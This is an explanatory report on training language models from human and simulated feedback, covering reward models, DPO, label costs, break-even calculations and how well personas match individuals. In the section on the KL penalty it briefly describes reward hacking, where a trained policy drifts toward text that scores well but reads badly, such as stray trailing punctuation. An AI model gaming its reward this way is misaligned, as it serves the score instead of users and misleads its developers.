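# Simulated persona feedback and human feedback for training language models: cost, agreement and sample size

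## How human or simulated judgements train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pretraining first teaches the model to continue text from the web and other sources, so it continues a prompt where a user would expect a reply. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large Llama model that receives the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues into loosely related web text. Further training turns such a model into an assistant. Part of that training needs somebody's opinion of which answers are better, because no formula defines a helpful tone or the right amount of detail.

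That opinion originally came from paid raters. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another language model gives the opinion. Developers now sometimes instruct that model to play a particular person or a typical user. Whether this simulated feedback can replace people depends on its cost, how closely it matches people's judgements, and how many simulated and human judgements a developer needs before trusting it.

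### From a judgement to a training signal

Lambert prints two answers to a beginner who asks a model how to sleep better. The short answer is a single sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The long one sets out a goal, steps for tonight, daily habits with a reason for each, a rule of thumb, and advice to see a clinician if the problem lasts. Both give sensible advice, so the choice between them depends on what the reader wants.

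A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which developers fine-tune a model on good example answers, sample two answers from it for each prompt, and collect a label for each pair. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that maps the conversation so far to a response.

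Labels on old pairs cannot score a new answer, so developers train a reward model on them. This is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. To connect numbers with choices, they use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a rater picks answer y₁ over answer y₂ is then

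P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Only the gap between the scores counts. A gap of zero means a 50% chance, and a gap of 0.85 means a 70% chance. Training adjusts the scores so as to minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. If the reward model scores the long sleep answer 0.85 above the terse one, it incurs a loss of about 0.36 for each rater who chose the long answer and about 1.2 for each who chose the terse one. When 70 raters in 100 choose the long answer, a gap of about 0.85 gives the lowest total loss. The formula has no place for the identity of the rater. The 30 people who wanted brevity leave their mark only by making the gap smaller.

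Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Without it, the policy can drift towards text that scores well but reads badly, a failure known as reward hacking. The penalty does not always prevent this. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had to strip stray full stops and spaces from the ends of their trained policies' summaries, and they suspected that reward hacking was the cause.

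The objective also magnifies majorities. Rafailov and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r / β) and then rescales. Suppose the starting model gives the two sleep answers equally often and β is 0.1. A reward gap of 0.85, which corresponds to a 70 to 30 split among people, then makes the long answer almost 5,000 times as likely as the terse one. A small systematic lean in the labels, whether they come from people or simulated personas, can therefore become a large lean in the model.

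Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues propose, does without a separate reward model. If the best policy follows from the reward, one can also work backwards and read the reward off the policy. It equals β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π is the policy and π₀ the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so that last term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on preference pairs:

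−log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))).

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

A language model can also rate answers directly during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues prompted one to score single answers from 1 to 10 and used the score as the reward. They averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so a model that puts 50% on 8, 30% on 7 and 20% on 6 gives 7.3. Using these scores as the reward addresses a weakness of reward models, which learn from the early policy's answers and become less reliable as the policy changes. However, the rating model has to run throughout training, whereas a labelling model can finish its work beforehand.

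### Five sources of judgement

None of these formulas depends on where a label or rating came from. A developer can therefore replace a person with a simulator without changing the training algorithm, but the algorithm will not detect whether the simulator is a poor substitute.

Human raters are the standard for judging everything else, but they disagree with each other. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) had people compare two assistants side by side on writing tasks and explain their choices. One participant wanted a longer reply and chose the slightly longer one. Another chose a reply because it came straight to the point, which suited a short blog post. The two sleep answers would divide people in the same way. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while labels from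 models have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but doesn't reduce a bias that all the labels share.

A generic LLM judge is a language model that rates responses without being told to adopt a persona. Lee and colleagues gave theirs a description of the task, the text and two candidate answers, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as its next output. These probabilities form a soft label, which for the sleep question might put 80% on the long answer. The order of the candidates affects the label. When they swapped the order, their smallest judge favoured the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and their largest did so in 18%. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

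A simulated persona is a language model that is given a description or record of a person and asked to judge as that person would. A persona based on a night-shift worker who reads on her phone might pick the terse sleep answer, and one based on a retired teacher who likes to know the reasons might pick the long one. A persona panel combines the ratings of several personas into one score. AlpacaFarm, a training simulator released in 2023 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), partly resembles such a panel. To imitate the spread of opinion among raters, it draws at random on 13 prompts and several language models, and adds noise. CRFM does not claim that it reproduces the opinions of any particular person.

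A role-playing user simulator writes the user's turns in a conversation instead of rating the answers. In the simplest version that Suh and colleagues tested, a prompt tells an ordinary language model that it is playing a human user, gives it a goal, and asks it not to be too detailed. Such a simulator might reply to the terse sleep answer with a polite question about caffeine, and to the long one by asking which step to try tonight.

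**A user simulator may supply only the conversation, while a separate judge supplies the reward.** Suh and colleagues let the simulated user and the assistant exchange up to five messages each. Two other language models then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of their scores. These judges could see the simulated user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it. A policy "trained on simulated users" may therefore get all its reward from generic LLM judges. One of their simulators was given randomly chosen persona instructions, such as "Be Impatient", which changed what the simulated user typed but not the scoring rules. These prompts only partly improved the trained assistants. An impatient simulated user who receives the long sleep answer may reply curtly, but a judge that was not told to be impatient still scores the answer.

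A fine-tuned user simulator learns to write the user's side of a conversation from real users' messages. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. Real users withhold information, rephrase confusingly and show frustration, so the simulator might reply to the long sleep answer with a single word such as "shorter". The simulator in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) learns from only one person's past role-playing conversations, including the points where that person left. Evaluation uses a separate scoring rubric.

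In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to do both jobs. It writes a private assessment of the assistant's last answer, with a rating from 1 to 5, and then writes the user's next message. The rating can serve directly as the reward. Such a simulator could give the terse sleep answer a 3 and then just ask about naps, as a real user may be dissatisfied without complaining. The messages in the training data came from real WildChat users, but the ratings are a model's estimates. The users did not score each answer, so Naous and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro infer what the user probably thought from the conversation, including the user's next message.

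### What it means for a simulator to agree with people

Fidelity is how closely simulated feedback matches the feedback real people give on the same material. A fidelity figure needs a measure, such as the share of matching choices or a correlation, and a level. At the individual level, the test is whether the persona built on Anna picks the answer Anna picks. At the group level, it is whether a panel reproduces the average, or the spread, of the feedback from the people it represents. A simulator can do well at one level and badly at the other. Suppose five people rate the long sleep answer out of 10, and two panels each contain one persona per person.

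| | Own rating | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Chloe | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Dev | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Ella | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Panel A matches the group's average exactly but is wrong about four of the five people. It shows Anna and Ben disliking an answer they like, and Dev and Ella liking one they dislike. Panel B is wrong only about Dev, but its average is one point too high because no opposite error cancels that one.

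Which panel is better depends on the purpose. On this question alone, using Panel A would not make a single policy for everybody any worse. Three in five people and three in five personas like the long answer, so a pooled reward model would learn the same preference from either group. But an assistant that adapts to each user would learn the wrong preference for four users out of five. Even for the single policy, Panel A gives the right result only because its errors happen to cancel, which gives little assurance that it will be right on the next question.

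People's inconsistency limits how well a simulator can be expected to match their choices. The human ceiling is how often people agree with each other, or with their own earlier choices when asked again. If Anna makes the same choice a month later on 80% of pairs, a persona that matches her on 72% has reached 90% of that ceiling.

Comparing a judge with the agreement between different people requires more care. On summaries of Reddit posts, Lee and colleagues report that their best judge agreed with human labels 78% of the time, against an earlier estimate of 73–77% for agreement between human raters. That does not make the judge a better rater than a person. Lee and colleagues scored it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, which probably raised its score. A judge can also exceed the agreement between people by siding with the majority. If 70% of people prefer the long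 sleep answer, two people drawn at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks the long answer agrees with 70% of people and is wrong about the other 30%.

All such figures require real judgements for comparison. A validated interaction is one on which the simulated feedback has been compared with a real person's judgement of the same interaction. Much of what is reported as validation does not meet this definition. Naous and colleagues tested their simulators' ratings on 4,000 held-out WildChat conversations, but the ratings they compared them with were again Gemini's estimates, so none of the 4,000 counts as validated. They also used 909 conversations on maths tutoring and document writing in which the human users had rated the assistant themselves. These do count, although each user gave only one rating for a whole conversation. On these conversations, the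 fine-tuned simulators' rank correlation with the users' ratings was between 0.38 and 0.40, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means no relation.

Even when a simulator writes realistic messages, the scores still need to be checked against human judgements. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* tests whether the simulator writes like a particular person by replaying that person's held-out conversations, having the simulator write the next message at each turn, and asking a judge to choose between that message and the one the person wrote. The study separately tests whether the scores match human judgements by comparing its rubric with those judgements.

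### Three questions for the evidence

Anyone who wants to replace human raters has to know each source's price per judgement, the time it takes, and the expert effort needed to write prompts, collect records of real people and check the results. They also have to know how well each source agrees with people at the level the intended use requires.

The usual way to compare a policy trained on simulated feedback with one trained on human feedback is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which one policy's output is preferred to the other's. To measure how well the policies serve people, these preferences must come from people. Agreement figures cannot show in advance which policy will be better. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models for summarisation on labels from the same judge under different prompts. One matched human preferences on 77.9% of held-out pairs and the other on 74.2%,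 but the less accurate model produced the better policy.

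## What human and simulated feedback cost in money, time and expert effort

In 2023 Lee and colleagues estimated that a preference label costs $0.06 from a language model and $0.67 from a person. They based both figures on list prices rather than actual spending. Their experiments used model labels from Google's own PaLM 2 and human labels from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had already released.

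The $0.06 is a sum over tokens, the words and pieces of words by which providers charge. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. To compare two summaries of a Reddit post, the judge read a prompt of 830 tokens and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. It did this twice, once for each order of the summaries:

2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) = $0.057.

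The human price is based on Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so labelling them would cost $0.67 at the middle of that range.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these sums leave out training raters, the higher pay of experts and setting up the model. The model's sum also leaves out its second reading of the prompt. The judge model writes its reasoning, then rereads the whole prompt with that reasoning attached before it picks a summary. A provider that bills both calls in full would charge about $0.11, which would reduce the model's cost advantage from nearly twelvefold to sixfold.

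For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a 25-question test to 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own answers more than 70% of the time, and paid them a median of $21 an hour. A thousand human comparisons cost $300, while a thousand simulated ones cost $6 in the version for training and $12 in the version for evaluation. The paper's introduction and Stanford CRFM's announcement describe simulated feedback as 45 times cheaper, which the abstract rounds to 50. For evaluation, simulated feedback is only 25 times cheaper.

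The announcement also advertised a full training run in 24 hours for $200, whereas crowd feedback "can take up to weeks and thousands of dollars". Simulated labels for the 10,000 training pairs would account for about $60 of that $200. Human labels for the same pairs cost $3,000, or $0.30 each. At $21 an hour, $0.30 pays for about 50 seconds of a rater's time, so the whole set takes around 140 hours to judge, or about nine hours for each of the 16 raters. Most of the weeks that crowd feedback can take are probably spent recruiting, testing and coordinating people.

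The price of $6 per thousand excludes the human labels used to validate the simulator. To show that it ranked training methods much as people do, Dubois and colleagues bought the $3,000 set of human labels and also had people evaluate ten systems, at $242 a system. This human feedback cost about $5,400 in total, compared with $200 for a simulated run. Later users can rely on the validation without paying for it again, as long as their prompts and models resemble the ones tested.

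### The 2023 label at late-2026 prices

Token prices have fallen a long way since GPT-4. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. An earlier copy of the list puts the small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. The summary comparison that Lee and colleagues priced uses 1,660 input tokens and 122 output tokens in total to compare the summaries in both orders. At these prices, it costs about $0.018 on Astra, $0.0045 on Sol and $0.0002 on Luna. If the human price is still $0.67, the model is cheaper by a factor of about 37, 150 or 3,000, depending on which model is good enough for the task.

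Any such factor goes out of date within months. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). This lowered the cost of the same summary comparison from about a quarter of a cent to a twentieth of a cent. GPT-6 Luna then halved that cost.

The number of tokens can rise, however. The 2023 judge wrote 61 tokens of reasoning, whereas many current models write long hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output. If Astra wrote 1,000 such tokens for each order, the label would cost almost $0.10, more than the original estimate.

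### Actual bills from a hate-speech study

The fullest recent account of these costs is *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), by Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, though it covers a different kind of label. They collected German comments from political parties' TikTok accounts and trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants. Human and model raters judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed those people negatively. The comments had a median length of 13 words. Choosing between two long answers from an assistant takes more reading and thought, so the prices do not carry over to preference pairs, but the cost breakdown is still useful because it shows where the money goes.

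Six crowdworkers, paid £9 an hour, labelled 5,000 comments for $416 including the platform's fee, or $0.083 per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or $0.001 per comment.

The human figure is a price per comment, which is higher than the price per judgement because three or six people read each of the 1,200 comments in the development and test set. The six workers made 8,150 judgements in 26 hours, at about $0.05 and 11 seconds each. By phase, about $250 of their $416 pay went to the development and test set, and about $165 went to the 3,800 training comments, which had one reader each.

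Hakimi and colleagues summarise the result as better classifiers at roughly one-tenth of the cost. That figure compares 3,800 human labels, to which they assign $316 of the total, with 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28. For 3,800 labels from each source, their figures are $316 for human labels and $4.10 for GPT-5.2 labels.

They fine-tuned each of four language models ten times on each set of labels, then scored the resulting classifiers against the majority vote of the human raters. The measure was macro-F1, which gives each of the two classes a score based on hits, misses and false alarms, then averages the two scores. A perfect result is 1.

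| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

Three of the four classifiers did about as well when trained on GPT-5.2's cheap labels as on the same number of crowd labels, and the fourth did better. Adding more GPT-5.2 labels helped three classifiers and hurt german-bert. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, roughly matched human labels only with the larger set. But classifiers trained on the large GPT-5.2 set gave 11–30% of their errors a confidence above 90%, compared with 2–14% for those trained on human labels. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence cases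 to people would miss more of these errors, and the price per label doesn't account for that.

Anyone who repeats the exercise with GPT-5.2 labels will still want people to label the test set. The total cost is then about $280 instead of $416, or a third less. The saving grows with the size of the training set, because the test set can stay the same size.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5 took 26 hours of GPU time to label the pool, which would cost about $73 at rental rates. With reasoning off, it took 2.5 hours, or about $7. Classifiers trained on the two full sets of labels scored within 0.008 of each other. Reasoning may help more with preference judgements on difficult answers, but it would be worth testing that before paying ten times as much.

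### The price of a persona

Before a persona can stand for a real individual, somebody has to collect that person's record.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui et al., 2025) surveyed Americans in four waves through the recruitment platform Prolific. In the first three waves, participants answered 500 questions about their personality, reasoning ability, economic choices and susceptibility to well-known biases. The fourth wave repeated 88 of those questions to measure how consistently people answer. Participants who completed all four waves spent 145 minutes on average and earned $37.

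A usable record costs a little more because some participants dropped out. The number of participants fell from 2,509 in the first wave to 2,058 in the last, and those who left kept their pay for the waves they had finished. Total pay was therefore about $82,000, or $40 per complete record. If the platform added a third, as it did for Hakimi and colleagues, each complete record cost $53. The participants who finished spent about 5,000 hours in total. Collecting the full set took about five weeks, from 29 January to early March 2025.

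*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) builds its personas from two-hour spoken interviews with more than 1,000 people, who could repeat the survey questions only after a two-week wait. An AI system conducted the interviews, so there were no human interviewers to pay, but the interviews still took participants' time. At the Twin-2K-500 survey's pay of about $15 an hour, paying participants for the interviews alone would cost about $30 a person.

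A developer can avoid the expense by reusing existing records. Toubia and colleagues released theirs to the public for free, but they describe American survey-takers in early 2025, so a company whose users are German nurses would have to collect its own. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) instead builds personas from existing socio-economic survey data collected for purposes unrelated to simulation.

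Running a persona can cost more than building it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) puts a person's answers to more than 500 questions into each persona's prompt, which comes to about 128,000 characters. At the usual rough rate of four characters per token, this adds 32,000 tokens to the 830 that a generic judge processes. Providers charge less to process text they have recently stored, so the price depends heavily on whether the developer arranges the work to reuse those answers. The table applies OpenAI's late-2026 prices to the summary comparison, again in both orders and without hidden reasoning. The prices for Luna come from the earlier copy of the price list.

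| Model | Generic judge | Persona, full record sent each time | Persona, stored record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.018 | $0.53 | $0.044 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.0045 | $0.13 | $0.011 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0002 | $0.007 | $0.0009 |

The last column leaves out the charge for storing the record, which on Astra is $0.32 for half an hour. Spread over 100 comparisons, that adds about a third of a cent to each.

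On the strongest model, a careless set-up therefore brings the price of one persona's judgement close to the $0.67 that a person's cost in 2023, and well above the $0.30 that Dubois and colleagues paid. Using a panel multiplies the price. Ten personas with stored records cost $0.44 per pair on Astra, compared with $6.70 for ten people. But training sets often have just one human label per pair, and a single $0.30 label costs less than the panel. Running the panel on Sol or Luna would make it cheaper than that label, but this is only an option if their judgements are good enough.

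Shortening a persona's record is the obvious way to save money, but it can reduce accuracy. When Toubia and colleagues replaced the full text with a summary, their personas' accuracy on unseen questions fell from 71.7% to 68.0%. Random guessing scores 59.2%, so the summary lost about 30% of the full text's advantage over guessing.

### Design and checking

Simulated feedback also takes skilled work that token prices don't include. Hakimi and colleagues began with a pilot in which ten people answered a single question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175, where 0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After reading the disagreements, the researchers split the question in two, and they later gave the same written guidelines to GPT-5.2. When they asked GPT-5.2 the single question instead, classifiers trained on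 3,800 of its labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower across all four base models. The published costs exclude the pilot and the design work, on the grounds that both sources of labels needed them equally. That is fair for a comparison, but a team that plans to hire no raters still needs to do this work, and without raters it may not discover that its question is ambiguous.

Choosing a prompt also requires human labels. Lee and colleagues compared their prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task for which human preferences already existed. At $0.67 each, that many labels would cost between $2,000 and $2,700 per task. To compare the finished policies, they then recruited people to rank the answers to about 2,000 prompts, with three raters per prompt, for a total of about 6,000 rankings. Developers have to pay for this final comparison whichever source of training labels they use, so it counts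 toward the cost of both human and simulated feedback.

To check the crowd's labels, Hakimi and colleagues asked an expert to relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them. Qwen3.5 disagreed with the expert on 29 comments, and in 26 of those cases the model labelled the comment hostile and the expert did not. The check was useful for a few hours of one person's time, but the cost table does not include the expert's fee.

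Developers have to repeat the check on a model's judgements when they switch to a new model or a new kind of task. Toubia and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI now lists as deprecated. Lee and colleagues warned that the PaLM 2 models in Google's cloud could change outside their control.

Simulation has a clearer advantage in time than in money. A Llama model on four graphics processors sorted all 277,902 TikTok comments by topic in 33 minutes, and OpenAI's discounted batch service returned the GPT-5.2 labels within a day. The crowd's 26 hours of work could also fit into a day if all six people worked at the same time, but they had to pass a test and complete a pilot first. The difference matters most when the developer wants to change something such as the rubric, because a model then needs another overnight run, while a crowd has to be briefed again. People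 could not supply the direct ratings for reinforcement learning on this scale, since every answer that the policy writes in training needs a score before the next update. Simulators that rate the conversation themselves also save the computing that a separate judge would use.

### The break-even number of labels

All these costs fit into one formula. Let p be the price of a human label and q the price of a simulated one. Let S be the extra set-up cost of simulation, over and above what the human route would need, and c the number of simulated judgements that people check. To collect n labels from people costs n × p. To simulate them costs S + n × q, plus c × p for the checks. The two routes cost the same when

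n* = (S + c × p) / (p − q).

Below n*, people are cheaper. Above it, simulation is, and each further label saves p − q.

Suppose that the extra set-up costs $5,000, which would pay for 50 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, and that people check 1,000 judgements. Both numbers are assumptions. At the 2023 prices of Lee and colleagues,

n* = ($5,000 + 1,000 × $0.67) / ($0.67 − $0.06) ≈ 9,300 labels.

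The accounts above don't include a price for an expert's label, so we also assume this one. At $100 an hour and six minutes per comparison, a label costs $10. The table also uses the other prices in this section. Every persona in the table runs on Astra.

| Case | Human label | Simulated label | Set-up | Checks | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | $0.67 | $0.06 | $5,000 | 1,000 | 9,300 |
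| Same task, Astra in late 2026 | $0.67 | $0.018 | $5,000 | 1,000 | 8,700 |
| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 prices | $0.30 | $0.006 | $5,000 | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| Persona, full record sent each time | $0.67 | $0.53 | $5,000 | 1,000 | 40,500 |
| Persona, stored record, 100 new records at $40 | $0.67 | $0.044 | $9,000 | 1,000 | 15,400 |
| Expert rater, generic judge on Astra | $10 | $0.018 | $5,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
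| Same, with four rounds of checks | $10 | $0.018 | $5,000 | 4,000 | 4,500 |

The fall in token prices since 2023 has hardly changed the first result, because q contributes so little to the formula. Even if simulation were free to run, it would take 8,500 labels to recover the set-up cost. For a generic judge, that break-even point depends mainly on the set-up cost and the price of the human labels it replaces. With crowdworkers at $0.30, a developer who wants one set of 10,000 labels would do better to hire them. In that case, simulation would make financial sense only if the developer reused the same set-up for several datasets or training runs.

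Using experts lowers the break-even point and makes it depend mainly on the number of checks. When q is close to zero, n* is approximately c + S / p. For the expert, the checks account for 1,000 labels and S / p for only 500. If each comparison took the expert half an hour and cost $50, the break-even point would be 1,100. It can never fall below the number of checks, so whether simulation saves money in expert fields depends largely on how many interactions people must validate. For 10,000 expert labels, human feedback would cost $100,000 and simulation a little over $15,000, two-thirds of which is the experts' pay for checking.

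The formula also treats a simulated label as worth one human label. If training needs m simulated labels to get the effect of one human label, q becomes m × q. With m = 5, the 2023 break-even point rises from 9,300 to 15,300, and with m = 12 simulation never becomes cheaper than human feedback. At the late-2026 Astra price, m = 5 raises the break-even point only from 8,700 to 9,800, so a developer can now afford enough extra labels to make up for noise, though extra labels don't correct bias.

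## Do simulated personas give the same verdict as the individual they stand for?

A persona's label can cost a fraction of a cent, but it is useful only if it is close to what the person would have said. The direct test is to give the persona questions that the real person has already answered and count how often the two answers match. When there are two options, they match 59% to 73% of the time in most such tests, compared with 50% for random guessing. Whether that is good enough depends on how the comparison is made.

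### Three measures on one set of ratings

Suppose Anna gives each of eight answers from an assistant a score out of 10, then scores them again a month later. Her simulated persona scores them once. For both Anna and the persona, a score of 5 or more means the answer is acceptable.

| Answer | Anna | Anna, a month later | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 9 |
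| D | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| G | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| H | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Accuracy is the share of answers on which two sets of ratings give the same verdict, acceptable or not. The persona matches Anna on answers A, B, C, D and H, so its accuracy is five out of eight, or 62.5%. A persona that accepted every answer would get the same score, because Anna accepts five of the eight.

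Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but chose which answers to accept at random. Anna accepts 5/8 and the persona 6/8, so by chance they would both accept an answer 47% of the time and both reject it 9% of the time, for a total of 56%. Kappa is then (0.625 − 0.5625) / (1 − 0.5625) = 0.14. The persona that accepts everything has a kappa of 0.

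Spearman's rank correlation ignores the cut-off and compares the order of the answers. If d is the difference between the two ranks of an answer, and there are n answers without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

The squared differences between Anna's ranks and the persona's add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/504 = 0.81. The persona matches Anna's order well but poorly predicts her cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Preference pairs depend only on the order, and the persona puts 23 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight answers in Anna's order. A simulated user that has to decide when to complain also needs an accurate cutoff.

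Anna rated the answers twice, and her agreement with herself serves as the human ceiling. She agreed with herself on seven of eight answers, with a kappa of 0.75 and a rank correlation of 0.93. The persona's accuracy is 62.5%, which is 71% of Anna's 87.5%. Its kappa is only 19% of hers, because kappa corrects for matches expected by chance.

When both options are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so agreement of 59–73% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.2 to 0.5.

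### Guessing a person's choice from a profile

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave language models a profile of a real person, a question and two responses, and asked which response that person would prefer. They compared each model's choice with the person's. They used four datasets. PRISM records how 1,500 people in 75 countries judged chatbot answers. OpinionQA contains answers to surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The third contains essays that people wrote after reading upsetting news articles, and the fourth links Reddit posts to facts about the people who wrote them.

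GPT-4, the best of the four models overall, matched the person on 94.6% of the Reddit items, 72.8% of the PRISM items, 63.5% of the OpinionQA items and 59.1% of the essay items. The average is 72.5%, but it falls to 65.1% without the Reddit set, where one of the two responses plainly reflects something in the profile. Dong and colleagues accept that this set may not test personal preference at all.

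They blame the profiles, because knowing that somebody is a doctor tells you little about what she likes to drink. They call this persona sparsity. If 63% of the people who fit a description prefer response A, the best possible guess is A for everyone, which is wrong for the other 37%. A stronger language model cannot reduce that error, because the description contains nothing that separates the two groups.

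If the argument is right, people given the same profiles should do no better than GPT-4. Dong and colleagues had crowdworkers guess respondents' answers to 300 OpinionQA questions. The majority vote of three workers matched the real respondent 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 on the same questions. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, since people and GPT-4 might both miss clues that a statistical model fitted to thousands of survey answers would pick up. GPT-4 is also an old model. A newer one may predict answers more accurately from the same profile, but the information in the profile would still limit its accuracy.

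The crowdworkers' 63.3% is not the human ceiling, because it measures only how much a stranger can infer from a profile.

### Letting the judge abstain

If profiles often lack the answer, a judge could decline to answer in those cases. Dong and colleagues asked each model to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and counted answers rated 80 or above as confident. They also repeated the test with profiles that contained only education, location and ethnicity, and with profiles that contained only religion. The table gives GPT-4's results, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

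| Dataset and profile | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, full profile | 480 of 3,015 | 80% | 63% |
| OpinionQA, three features | 239 of 3,015 | 83% | 61% |
| OpinionQA, religion only | 10 of 3,015 | 40% | 59% |
| PRISM, full profile | 120 of 991 | 90% | 73% |
| PRISM, three features | 115 of 988 | 90% | 71% |
| PRISM, religion only | 92 of 995 | 88% | 73% |

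On OpinionQA, abstention works as intended because GPT-4 is right far more often when it is confident, and its confidence falls to almost nothing when the profile contains only one feature. The richer profile helps a little, by almost five points over religion alone.

On PRISM, GPT-4 did as well knowing only a person's religion as it did with the full profile, and it was nearly as confident. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the responses, which often differ so much in quality that the better one is obvious whoever is asking. The 73% is weak evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for an individual, because an LLM judge with no profile would probably have scored about the same.

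A developer who used GPT-4's verdicts only when it was confident would still need people for 84% of the judgements on OpinionQA and 88% on PRISM. On PRISM, the confident cases also seem to be those where personal taste matters least, so they would add little to data meant to teach a model how people differ.

The threshold doesn't carry over between models either. Cohere's Command R+ reached 80 on only 2 of 3,015 OpinionQA questions, while GPT-3.5 reached it on 2,890 of 2,992 and was right on 57% of them. Each new model needs its own threshold, and finding it requires answers from real people. Offering the judge a tie as a third option works less well, because the models rarely chose it. On the essay items, GPT-4's accuracy with the tie option was 41.7%, compared with 33% for random choice.

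### When people imitate the persona too

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built PERSONA, a preference dataset whose judges are all synthetic. They sampled attributes from individual American census records, added personality traits, and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle, producing 1,586 personas. GPT-4 then answered each question without seeing the persona and rewrote its answer to suit the persona. Each of the 317,200 pairs is labelled on the assumption that the persona prefers the rewritten answer. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had written both answers, so this is mostly a check of the model against itself.

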